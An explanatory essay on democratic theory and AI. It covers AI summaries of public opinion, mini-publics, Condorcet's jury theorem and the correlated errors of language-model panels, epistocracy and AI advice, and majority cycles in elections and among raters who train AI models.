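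The most important point in Revel and Pénigaud's argument is that a gap between the public and its representatives is less worrying than a claim that there isn't one. A council that claimed to have captured the people's will perfectly could treat a resident who objected as someone resisting her own will, leaving her no grounds to challenge it. If the council admits a gap, residents can say that it has misread them. Revel and Pénigaud draw on the French philosopher Claude Lefort, who described the place of power in a democracy as empty, meaning that no ruler can embody the people.

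This complicates the test of whether a society is misaligned. A lasting gap is still a reason to complain, but if officials announced that their software had closed it, residents would find it harder to correct them, whether or not the announcement was true.

Revel and Pénigaud give further reasons not to make AI summaries binding. Voters can see that each ballot counts once, but nobody can see how a language model weighs one paragraph against another, so people can't give informed consent to the result. Citizens also can't hold a model responsible as they can an elected official. And if people came to regard a system as wiser than themselves, they might defer to it completely and stop governing themselves. They conclude that summaries should be "bending rather than binding", influencing public debate and putting pressure on officials.

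This is a good rule, but hard to enforce. If busy councillors follow the summary every time, it binds the city in practice, though not in law. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that leaders could use summaries to justify decisions they have already made. The tool they propose might make this harder to detect. A language model would question each person about her views and then summarise everyone's answers, possibly without the predicted rankings that make the Habermas Machine partly open to inspection. One safeguard would be to publish the original answers and let outsiders produce rival summaries, so that councillors would have to say which they were relying on and why.

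### Whether a small group can stand in for the public

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a similar worry about groups of people. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), she criticises proposals to let *mini-publics* make decisions for everyone. A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue and discuss it, as in a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly. Lafont argues that deliberation makes the members less like the people they are supposed to represent.

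Before their weekend together, the 300 residents in the deliberative poll resembled the rest of the city, with 58 percent in favour of fast approvals. Afterwards, 41 percent were in favour, while opinion in the rest of the city had not changed. If the council follows the 300, it asks everyone else to accept a conclusion without having considered the reasons for it, which Lafont calls blind deference. A resident who supports fast approvals can't assume that she would have changed her mind, because 41 percent of the participants still supported them at the end.

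One reply is that a mini-public needn't decide anything. Residents can treat its findings like advice from a friend who has read the documents, and ask what changed the participants' minds. This reply is better than saying that people already defer to councillors and juries, because residents can vote councillors out, and a jury decides one case under laws that others made. Lafont herself supports mini-publics that start a wider debate or challenge the majority's current opinion. The council could publish both figures with the arguments that participants found most persuasive, and let other residents test them.

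A mini-public used in this way doesn't need to match the city as closely. A close match is hard to achieve. Revel and Pénigaud put the usual acceptance rate for invitations to citizens' assemblies at 8 to 13 percent, and organisers can correct for age or income more easily than for interest in politics.

### Lasting publics

Some political scientists think that this approach starts from the wrong kind of group. Members of a mini-public meet, discuss and go home, whereas most political change comes from parties, unions, churches and campaigns that last for years. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that a public comes into being when people affected by a common problem recognise it and act together. On this view, people bring their interests with them, and they discover what they want, and what they would give up for it, by working with allies and bargaining with opponents. They also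 have a reason to accept defeat, because they expect to compete again and may win next time.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* opens with the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which many people in the early 2000s thought was unfair. Over 20 years of repeated consultations, doctors, patients and advocates arrived at a new algorithm that weighs ten variables, and medical practitioners and patient groups praised it. Tessler's team uses the case to show why faster deliberation would be valuable. A defender of lasting publics would answer that people with opposed interests accepted the compromise partly because they had spent so long arguing with one another, and that they would not have given the same support to a well-worded statement produced in an afternoon.

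The answer is persuasive where a decision needs people's cooperation for years afterwards. But organised groups are unequal. The city's landlords probably have an association with a lawyer, while tenants who have just lost their support may have only the launderette. Random selection gives these tenants some chance of being heard without having to organise first. It gives them no way to make the council act on what it hears, so they would still need allies who stayed involved after the mini-public ended.

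The tools could also serve lasting groups. Tessler's team suggests that political parties could use AI mediation to draft their platforms, and that neighbourhood associations and school boards could use it too. A tenants' union could use it to find out where its members disagree before negotiating with the council. The union's members would have more at stake than the volunteers in the 2024 trials, and the team leaves open whether people would still take part in good faith once the result could affect their lives.

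## The view that majorities find right answers, and whether AI panels do

Discussion can correct people's mistakes as well as shape what they want. Most of the city's residents might agree that poorer tenants should be able to stay, but disagree about whether the fast planning approvals are driving them out. The answer to that question doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. *Epistemic democrats* think many political questions have better and worse answers, and that democratic decisions deserve respect because they tend to be correct by a standard independent of the vote.

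Rousseau can also be read as treating a vote as a judgment about the common interest. If residents vote on whether a flood barrier serves that interest, rather than whether they want one, a resident who loses has some reason to think she was mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld argued in 1988 that Rousseau's case for popular rule resembles an informal version of Condorcet's jury theorem, though a later critic questioned this historical claim.

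### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's *jury theorem* (1785) applies when an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, and they judge independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of judges and approaches certainty.

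For *n* judges, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*, so each term is the probability that exactly *k* of them are right. Three judges who are each right 60 percent of the time are all right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. The same formula gives these results for larger groups:

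| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | If 51% | If 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% | under 0.1% |

If judges are each independently right 60 percent of the time, adding two to a group helps because they are more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. They can change the result only if the existing majority won by a single vote and both newcomers disagree with it. In that case, one judge's vote broke a tie among the others. The chance that this judge is wrong and both newcomers are right is 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.144, while the chance that this judge is right and both newcomers are wrong is 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.096.

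When judges are right 40 percent of the time, the two figures swap, and each pair of judges added makes the majority less likely to be right. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks this could easily happen in politics. People who know nothing about a question might do as well as a coin toss, but people with a systematic prejudice can do much worse. If most residents wrongly believe that tenants who lose housing support were cheating, a larger vote on the benefits rules will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

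Estlund also objects that voters need to be better than chance by a significant margin. In his own example, he describes a majority of 1,000 people who are each right 51 percent of the time as almost certain to be right, but the probability in the table is only about 74 percent. It would take about 10,000 such people to reach 98 percent. A national electorate is large enough for near certainty, provided its members are independent.

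His remaining objection is that many political choices have more than two options, and the best one may have dropped out before the final vote. In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to more than two options. Under plurality rule, each voter only needs to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. With four options, being right 30 percent of the time could be enough. But the extension doesn't help if whoever drew up the ballot left out the best option.

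### When the judges share their mistakes

The assumption that judges are independent is harder to defend than the assumption that they are competent. Suppose that, with probability *c*, all the judges copy the same signal, such as a newspaper report, which is right 60 percent of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time, so none has become less competent.

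If *c* is 0.5, a majority of 101 judges is right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98, or about 79 percent, compared with 98 percent when they never copy. Adding judges can raise the 0.98 toward 1 but doesn't change the 0.6, so the majority can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many judges there are. If *c* is 0.9, the limit is 64 percent.

A secret ballot stops residents from copying one another's votes, but they may still have read the same misleading report, learned the same false theory at school or trusted the same witness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such common causes usually make errors correlated.

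Later theorems require less independence. One approach requires only that votes be independent given their common causes, so two residents may read the same report as long as each interprets it independently. This is much more plausible, but it makes it harder to assume that voters are competent, because some reports mislead most of their readers. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann therefore replaced the assumption that voters are always better than chance with the assumption that they tend to be. This means that, for any margin, voters must beat chance by that margin at least as often as they fall below chance by the same margin.

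Suppose the evidence points to the right answer on 80 percent of questions, and each resident is right 70 percent of the time on those. On the other 20 percent the evidence is misleading, and each resident is right only 30 percent of the time. One resident is then right 62 percent of the time overall. A majority of 101 residents gets nearly all of the first group of questions right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it is right about 80 percent of the time. Adding more residents can't raise its accuracy above 80 percent, because most residents will still be misled on the remaining questions.

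This claim is more modest than Condorcet's and easier to believe. It also gives epistemic democrats a reason to care about newspapers, public records and honest consultation summaries, since these affect how often the evidence misleads everyone at once.

### Landemore's case for diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Democratic Reason* (2013), argues that including everyone makes a group smarter because people think in different ways. She relies partly on a model of problem-solving by the economist Lu Hong and the political scientist Scott Page. In the model, people search for better solutions using their own methods, and each stops when her methods find no improvement. The best individual searchers often use similar methods and stop at the same place. A more varied group can keep going, because when one member gets stuck, another may find an improvement.

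Ten planners, for instance, might all conclude that the city can't build flats without moving tenants out. A tenant who knows that a car park beside the estate is empty could offer a better plan, even if she would do worse than any of the planners on most questions. Since nobody knows in advance whose knowledge will be needed, Landemore thinks the safest policy is to include everyone, first in discussion and then in a vote.

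Diversity can also help when nobody changes her mind. For numerical estimates, Page pointed out that the squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three residents estimate that 20, 50 and 80 households left a district last year, and the true number is 60. Their squared errors average 700 and the variance is 600, so the formula gives a squared error of 100 for their average. This is correct, since their average is 50, which is 10 too low.

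The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial once its assumptions are stated properly. Landemore's argument doesn't depend entirely on the theorem, but without it she needs evidence that the people a democracy includes bring different methods and knowledge. Discussion could also make these people more alike. If everyone hears the same evidence, their votes become less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually improves people's judgement enough to be worthwhile, but accepts that it can also spread misleading evidence and the influence of bad opinion leaders.

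### Votes among AI models

A public office could try to use the jury theorem by asking several AI models the same question and following the majority. Britain's Department for Transport already does something like this when it assigns themes to consultation responses. Extra models cost little, so an office could soon have a panel of a hundred. Whether the panel would be more reliable than one model depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

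In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with existing answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

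Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when from different companies. An office would naturally choose the best models for its panel. These make fewer mistakes, so the panel may still improve, but the remaining mistakes will be harder to correct by voting.

Random guessing is a low bar, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the same "mistaken" answer may both be right. Studies that hold actual votes are more useful here, because they show how much accuracy a panel gains:

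| Study | Panel | Result of voting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | Models grading other models' answers | 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent judges would achieve | No meaningful gain over the best single judge |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 models answering legal questions | 84.3% correct | Best single model: 90.5% |
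| *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) | Three classifiers labelling speakers in city council recordings | 87.7% correct | Best single classifier: 86.7% |

In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions. The majority often outvoted it, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. An office that didn't already know the answers would have no easy way to tell when to trust the minority. It would do better to follow the best model, but it would first have to find that model by testing them all on questions with known answers.

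Voting raised the council classifiers' accuracy by only one percentage point. All three used the same model and differed in the examples or stretch of recording they received. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* treats the gain as consistent with Condorcet's theorem when errors are weakly correlated. But three independent classifiers with individual accuracies of 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote, so most of the gain that the theorem predicts for independent voters was missing.

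A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) helps explain why larger panels add so little. If *N* models are each right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With no correlation, this variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.44, nine models give about the same variance as two independent ones, and a hundred models give about the same variance as 2.2 independent ones.

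*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested two methods that give more weight to the votes of judges who seem more accurate. These methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panels and independent judges. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) reports better results from weighting, but its task was detecting emotions in text, and a method that suits one task may not suit another.

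Unanimity among models from different companies is also weaker evidence than it looks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic's Claude family on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on the same six questions, though not necessarily with the same answer. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it confidently when asked again. An official who compared two models on such a question would see only confident agreement. The sample is small, however, and some results weren't statistically significant.

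None of this shows that people would do better. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that human crowds often have only a modest advantage over a randomly chosen member. Kim and colleagues report some direct evidence that models are more alike than people. In a 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. But creative tasks have no right answer, so the study doesn't show that people make more varied mistakes about law or housing than models do.

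The city should measure a panel's accuracy instead of calculating it from the number of models. If nine models vote that a block of flats won't displace anyone, the council should check how often that panel has been right about earlier blocks.

### Citizens who all ask the same few models

Voters can lose their independence even if no office uses an AI panel. Suppose a city has 10,001 voters, each right 60 percent of the time when she judges for herself, and a popular chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time. Each voter has a 30 percent chance of copying the chatbot's answer and otherwise judges for herself.

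Each voter's chance of being right rises to 69 percent. But when the chatbot is wrong, only the 70 percent of voters who think for themselves can be right, and 60 percent of them are, which is 42 percent of the electorate. The majority is therefore wrong whenever the chatbot is, or 10 percent of the time. Without the chatbot, the majority of 10,001 independent voters would almost never have been wrong.

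This is a version of the *opinion leader* model, which Philip Boland and two colleagues introduced in 1989. If each voter copied the chatbot less than one-sixth of the time, more than half of this large electorate would still be right when the chatbot was wrong. Above one-sixth, the electorate would be only as reliable as the chatbot, even if most voters still thought for themselves.

The comparison makes the electorate without the chatbot look better than it was, since real voters were never independent. If everyone previously relied on a newspaper that was right 60 percent of the time, a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time would be a large improvement. But voters lose the chance to notice and correct its errors. A company could also design a chatbot to change people's minds, but this danger exists even if nobody intends it.

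Competition between chatbots would help only if they made different mistakes. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring, which used real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random and independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference. But applicants rejected because of a mistake that many models shared couldn't escape it by applying elsewhere, and voters who check one chatbot's answer against another's may have the same problem.

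People who do consult several models may also misread disagreement among them. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers would visibly split, with at least two on each side. For 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but the user sees such a split on about 61 percent of questions and might wrongly conclude that the answer is uncertain. A close vote is still a fair reason for doubt. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time on average, but only about 84 percent of the time when the vote is eight to six.

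When advisers make the same mistakes, the danger is instead that too much agreement makes the user overconfident. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent. A resident who asks three chatbots about the evictions and gets the same answer from each may think she has three pieces of evidence when she has little more than one.

### Whether political questions have right answers

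The theorem applies only if one option is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. There is a correct answer to whether fast approvals push tenants out, but there may not be one to whether the city should accept some displacement in return for lower rents, because people can agree on every fact and still weigh the two differently.

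An epistemic democrat needs only a standard that is settled before the vote and doesn't depend on it. She doesn't have to claim that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. For example, if residents already agree that nobody should lose a home because of an administrative error, they can be right or wrong about whether a benefits rule respects that principle. Often the problem is that the ballot question is unclear. Some residents may vote for the plan they think is best for the city and others for the one they think is best for themselves, so they are answering different questions.

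Nicholas Miller suggested in 1986 that majorities might get the right answer even when people vote for their own interests. Suppose each resident is trying to judge whether a plan would be good for her. If residents are usually right about this and their errors are independent, the majority will usually pick the plan that is good for most of them. This is close to the populist standard, but the correct result depends on what benefits people rather than on what they say they want. Like May's argument for majority rule, it leaves out how much each person has at stake. A plan that slightly benefits 60 percent of residents and makes the others lose their homes would count as correct.

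The problem is worse for AI panels. The studies of voting among models all rely on answer keys, which exist for law exams and science questions. There is no answer key for how to weigh a tenant's home against lower rents, so nobody can show that a panel gets that question right more than half the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that one motive for letting the public choose an AI system's values is uncertainty about whether moral questions have objective answers, but that anyone who then defends the public's choice with the jury theorem assumes they do.

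### Experts and the right to rule

If the goal is correct decisions, the city might do better to ask only experts. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem applies to experts too. If eleven independent experts are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 99 percent of the time, slightly more often than the majority of 101 residents who are each right 60 percent of the time.

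With full independence, 10,001 residents would do better still. But if both groups copy a common signal half the time, and each group's signal is only as reliable as a single member, the residents will be right at most 80 percent of the time, however many vote, while the eleven experts will be right 89 percent of the time. The argument from numbers is therefore weakest when voters copy a common signal, which seems to be the most realistic case.

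The theorem doesn't even support giving each person one vote. When judges are independent and differ in ability, the most accurate rule weights each vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the judge's probability of being right. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time would get about 3.4 times the vote of a resident who is right 60 percent of the time. An AI system that was right 99 percent of the time would get more than eleven times the resident's vote and would nearly always decide the result in a small committee.

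Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, uses the word *epistocracy* for rule by those who know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the case for it in three steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats reject one of the first two steps, saying that politics is a matter of preference or that knowledge is evenly spread. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and argues against the third step.

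He calls the move from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. In a debate with Caplan published by Cato Unbound (2006), he uses the example of religion. If being correct entitled people to rule, Catholics could impose their laws on everyone else if Catholicism were true. Most people think that would be wrong even if it were true, because other citizens can reasonably doubt it.

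Estlund concludes that expertise justifies authority only if everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept the claim to expertise. Someone who believes that his own race should rule is not reasonable, so he has no veto. But a reasonable citizen might worry that well-educated voters share some unidentified bias, just as earlier elites failed to notice their prejudices about race and sex. Because this worry is reasonable, Estlund doesn't need to show that the bias exists.

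Caplan objected that majorities boss people about too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but said that some bosses are legitimate. His account of when they are is *epistemic proceduralism*, which holds that a democratic decision has authority because it came from a procedure that tends to make good decisions, and that people with any reasonable point of view can accept as doing so. He uses this to explain why an election is better than a coin flip, his example against pure proceduralists.

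Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't release a prisoner just because he thinks the jury was wrong. But if courts chose verdicts at random, the jailer would have much less reason to respect them. Even a wrong verdict binds people, because trials are good at finding the truth. Democracy likewise needs to be better than chance, but it doesn't need to be as accurate as the jury theorem implies. Estlund thinks this modest accuracy is more likely to come from open discussion than from large numbers of votes.

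The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that knowing more doesn't give someone authority over others, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling. A defendant could fairly object to a jury that ignored the evidence, even if nobody had a right to replace it. In an article that Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* on Bet On It, Brennan says that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. This seriously challenges Estlund, whose view requires voters to be reasonably competent. Estlund's best reply is that any test to exclude bad voters would also need general acceptance, and reasonable people would disagree about who should write it.

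The same reply applies to an accurate AI system, at least for now. Suppose the city had a system that correctly predicted the effects of every planning decision for ten years. Residents would have good reason to consult it about displacement, and a council would be foolish to ignore it. But its record would cover only predictions, and residents could reasonably suspect that its developers' values had influenced its judgements about whose interests should come first.

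If every reasonable person came to accept that the system made better decisions on moral questions too, Estlund's test would not clearly prevent it from ruling. Christiano and Pettit would still object, because citizens would have no equal say and no control over the system. People who find rule by an agreed expert unacceptable therefore need a reason beyond Estlund's, most obviously the proceduralist arguments about equality and domination.

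Anne Jeffrey defends a compromise she calls limited epistocracy. Governments already hand urgent and complicated problems to expert bodies, and she thinks this can be compatible with the political inclusion of citizens if those bodies give citizens several workable options instead of a single order. The city's system could offer three housing plans, with its forecast of who would have to move under each, and let the elected council choose. The council would still need the power to add a fourth, because the system might have left out the plan that lets the tenants stay.

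## Whether majorities contradict themselves often enough to matter

A majority cycle leaves a council with no option that beats all the others, so Riker's argument about agendas is strongest if cycles are common. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard, Riker thought they were almost universal, and that people seldom notice them because they don't know one another's full rankings. A populist can reply that cycles hardly ever happen, so governments usually have a majority preference to follow.

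### The odds if rankings were random

Early estimates assumed that every possible ranking is equally likely, an assumption social choice theorists call *impartial culture*. There are six ways to rank three options, so three voters can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Twelve of these, or 5.6 percent, produce a majority cycle.

In a very large electorate, the chance of a cycle among three options is about 8.8 percent. Option A has an even chance of beating B and the same chance of beating C. If these results were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time. But voters who rank A above B are also more likely to rank it above C, which raises the chance to 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 30.4 percent. B and C each have the same chance of beating both others, so one option does so about 91.2 percent of the time, and there is a cycle the rest of the time.

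The probability of a majority cycle rises towards certainty as the number of options grows. *Condorcet cycles*, a web page that promotes a rival voting system, reports simulations in which cycles left no clear winner 9 percent of the time with three candidates and 68 percent of the time with 20.

Real rankings aren't random, however. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, points out that impartial culture is the assumption that makes cycles most likely. People live in the same world and have similar basic needs, so their rankings tend to be alike. In a large electorate, even a slight similarity makes cycles unlikely. Suppose each resident has a 52 percent chance of preferring a park to flats, the same chance of preferring flats to a market, and the same chance of preferring a park to a market. Among 101 residents, the majority would go the other way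 on any one of these questions about a third of the time. Among 100,000 it almost never would, so the park would almost always win.

This argument holds only if the slight preferences point in a consistent direction. If they went in a circle, a larger electorate would make a cycle more certain, so the argument depends on what people's preferences are actually like.

### What polls and elections show

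Most ballots record only a first choice, so researchers usually look for cycles in surveys. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (2025), by Salvatore Barbaro and Anna-Sophie Kurella, examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle. An earlier draft reported one exception, but even that would be only 0.4 percent of the polls, far below the 8.8 percent that random rankings would produce with just three options.

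Kurrild-Klitgaard describes a likely cycle that Warren Smith identified in Romania's 2009 presidential election. Head-to-head polls suggested that most voters preferred Crin Antonescu to Traian Băsescu, Băsescu to Mircea Geoană, and Geoană to Antonescu. Smith put the probability of at least one cycle above 99 percent. But Băsescu beat Geoană in the run-off by only 50.33 percent to 49.66, and there may have been fraud. If a majority in fact preferred Geoană to Băsescu, Geoană would have beaten both of the others head-to-head, and there would have been no cycle among the three.

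Cycles may be more common in small bodies. Eerik Lagerspetz studied ten presidential elections by Finland's electoral college and found cycles in two, possibly three. When members vote in party blocs, each party acts like a single voter, and with so few voters, differences are less likely to cancel out.

The survey evidence supports populists, but it covers only the parties and candidates that people could vote for. Dowding notes that a short ballot makes cycles rarer by leaving out most of the options that citizens might have wanted. He takes this to support Riker, since the votes still don't show people's preferences among everything a society could do. The polls therefore suggest that the public can usually choose consistently among the options it is offered, but this falls short of a complete popular will.

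### One of Riker's cases

Riker also relied on historical examples, which Mackie set out to re-examine in *Democracy Defended*. Mackie had led a forestry workers' cooperative and worked for an elected official before he went to graduate school, where the theories of democratic chaos looked nothing like the politics he had known. He was also alarmed when someone told him that China needed a dictatorship because Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless.

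One of Riker's cases began in August 1846, when President James Polk asked Congress for $2 million to negotiate peace with Mexico and acquire land from it. David Wilmot, a Democratic congressman, proposed an amendment to ban slavery from any land acquired. The House of Representatives could provide no money, money without the ban, or money with the ban. Riker claimed that the members' preferences among these options formed a cycle, and that the option they wanted least, no money, prevailed at first.

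Nearly all northern members supported the amendment and nearly all southern members opposed it, according to House Divided, a history website at Dickinson College. The House then passed the amended bill, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Wilmot Proviso*. If members voted for what they wanted, one majority preferred the amended bill to the original, and another preferred it to no bill. The amended bill would then have beaten both alternatives, so there would have been no cycle. In *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, his chapter on the case, Mackie says that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record.

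The money bill failed because the Senate ran out of time. John Davis, a Whig senator from Massachusetts, planned to speak until there was only enough time left to vote on the bill, not to remove the ban. But the two chambers' clocks differed by eight minutes, and the House adjourned before the Senate could vote, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *The Wilmot Proviso*. Mackie blames the failure on "mischiefs and blunders", not on any deep instability in what majorities wanted.

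Critics complained that Riker's school had surveyed nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only about a dozen examples of someone rigging an agenda. Mackie argues that in each case either nobody rigged the agenda or the evidence that someone did is very weak. Dowding calls these case studies the best part of Mackie's book.

Dowding finds Mackie less convincing on theory, and thinks he was wrong to ignore one good example. In 1978, Charles Plott and Michael Levine described how they had manipulated a flying club's decision about which plane to buy. Mackie set the case aside because he found it distasteful, which is a poor reason. But the case also supports part of Mackie's argument, because Dowding thinks it shows how much a manipulator depends on knowing more than everyone else, and professional politicians are harder to fool than members of a flying club.

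### Options that lie along a line

One explanation for why cycles are rare is that people often judge options along a single line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive. Suppose five councillors are deciding how tall a block of flats should be. Their ideal heights are 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20 storeys, and each likes a building less the further its height is from her ideal in either direction. Preferences like these are called *single-peaked*.

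In 1948, the economist Duncan Black proved that single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles, and that the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Here that favourite is 6 storeys. The councillors who want 2, 4 and 6 storeys all vote for 6 over anything taller, and those who want 6, 10 and 20 all vote for it over anything shorter. The councillor who wants 20 gains nothing by demanding 40, because 6 is still in the middle.

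The planning committee could not arrange flats, a park and a market along a line so that every member's preferences were single-peaked. That would require a middle option that nobody ranked last, but Amir ranked the market last, Beth ranked flats last and Carol ranked the park last.

A large population will almost always include some people whose rankings don't fit the line. List, Luskin and colleagues therefore measured how close a group comes to being single-peaked in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They found the order of the options that fits the most people's rankings, and used the share of people it fits as the group's score. If 50 of 100 residents rank the market last, 35 rank flats last and 15 rank the park last, the best order puts the park in the middle. It fits the 85 people who don't rank the park last, so the score is 85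 percent. In their simulations, higher scores made cycles less likely.

They used this score to test whether discussion makes cycles less likely. Their data came from nine deliberative polls, which covered 13 issues:

| Issues | Average score before | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Little discussed beforehand: electricity policies in six Texas polls, and sharing property taxes between towns around New Haven | 49% | +14 points |
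| In between: broader goals for electricity in three Texas polls | 31% | +12 points |
| Widely discussed beforehand: the British monarchy, an Australian republic, and New Haven's airport | 75% | −1 point |

The average increase across all 13 issues was 10 points. The largest was on New Haven's property taxes, where the four options ranged from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. This gave participants an obvious line along which to order the options. Participants in Texas had to construct one, perhaps by learning that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still.

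The evidence suggests that learning mattered and that participants weren't just copying the opinions of politicians they liked. On the issues with enough factual questions to test this, the score rose by 15 points among people who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less. Discussion helped people agree on what the disagreement was about, but it didn't generally bring their first choices closer together.

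In eight of the 13 cases, discussion also changed the Condorcet winner. This supports the deliberative democrats' claim that an opinion poll can miss what people would want after thinking about it. It is awkward for populists, because a majority preference can be consistent before discussion and still have a different winner afterward.

Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, doubts that this kind of evidence shows that discussion removes cycles. He accepts that discussion made preferences more single-peaked in a related experiment in the New Haven poll. But those preferences already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so there was no cycle to remove. A better test would start with a group whose preferences form a cycle.

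### Budgets, where cycles are hardest to avoid

Many political decisions can't be reduced to a single scale. Suppose three councillors must decide how much to spend on housing and how much on parks. Each has an ideal budget and prefers budgets closer to it. On a chart with housing on one axis and parks on the other, their three ideals form a triangle. If a budget doesn't lie on the side between two councillors' ideals, moving it towards the nearest point on that side brings it closer to both ideals. Since no budget can lie on all three sides, there is always another budget that two of the three councillors would prefer.

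Ingham points out that this is the normal case when options vary in two or more ways, as in McKelvey's theorem. Surveys like those of Barbaro and Kurella can't detect the problem, because they cover a short list of parties or candidates, while a budget can take endless forms. Discussion wouldn't necessarily help either, because councillors might agree that the budget is about both housing and parks, and Black's result requires options that can be arranged along a single line.

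Mackie replies that, in practice, majority decisions don't land all over the chart. Theorists can calculate a region, usually small and near the centre, where they expect majority votes to end up. William Bianco and colleagues found that 93 percent of the outcomes of earlier voting experiments fell inside this region. Mackie accepts that the region can be very large when people are only dividing money between themselves, but notes that legislatures tend to share money widely, perhaps out of fairness.

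Ingham says this confuses cycles in a committee's decisions with cycles in its preferences. A committee may settle on a budget and never change it, even though its preferences form a cycle and a majority would rather have had something else. He is right about the distinction, but Mackie's evidence still matters for judging a society. If every budget that could win is close to the centre, a government that picks one of them isn't far from what most people want.

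### Cycles among people who train AI models

Cycles could also arise in the majority preferences of the raters whose feedback developers use to train AI models. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of a cycle in the raters' majority preferences is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where *n* is the number of answers and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But the proof assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random, either with all rankings equally likely or with some answers tending to rank higher than others, so it doesn't show how often cycles occur in real training data. Even if a cycle did occur among poor answers, it would do little harm if one good answer beat them all.

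*TASTE* (2026) counted cycles among real designers judging AI-generated graphics. For each of nine criteria, such as typography, the paper compared the rate of cycles in 80 cases with the 21.1 percent expected from random preferences. None of the nine rates exceeded 21.1 percent, and four were significantly lower. The paper concludes that the designers had a weak shared taste that varied a lot between individuals. If they had belonged to factions with opposed tastes, cycles should have been more common than chance. People rating written political answers might well form such factions, so the result may not carry over to them.

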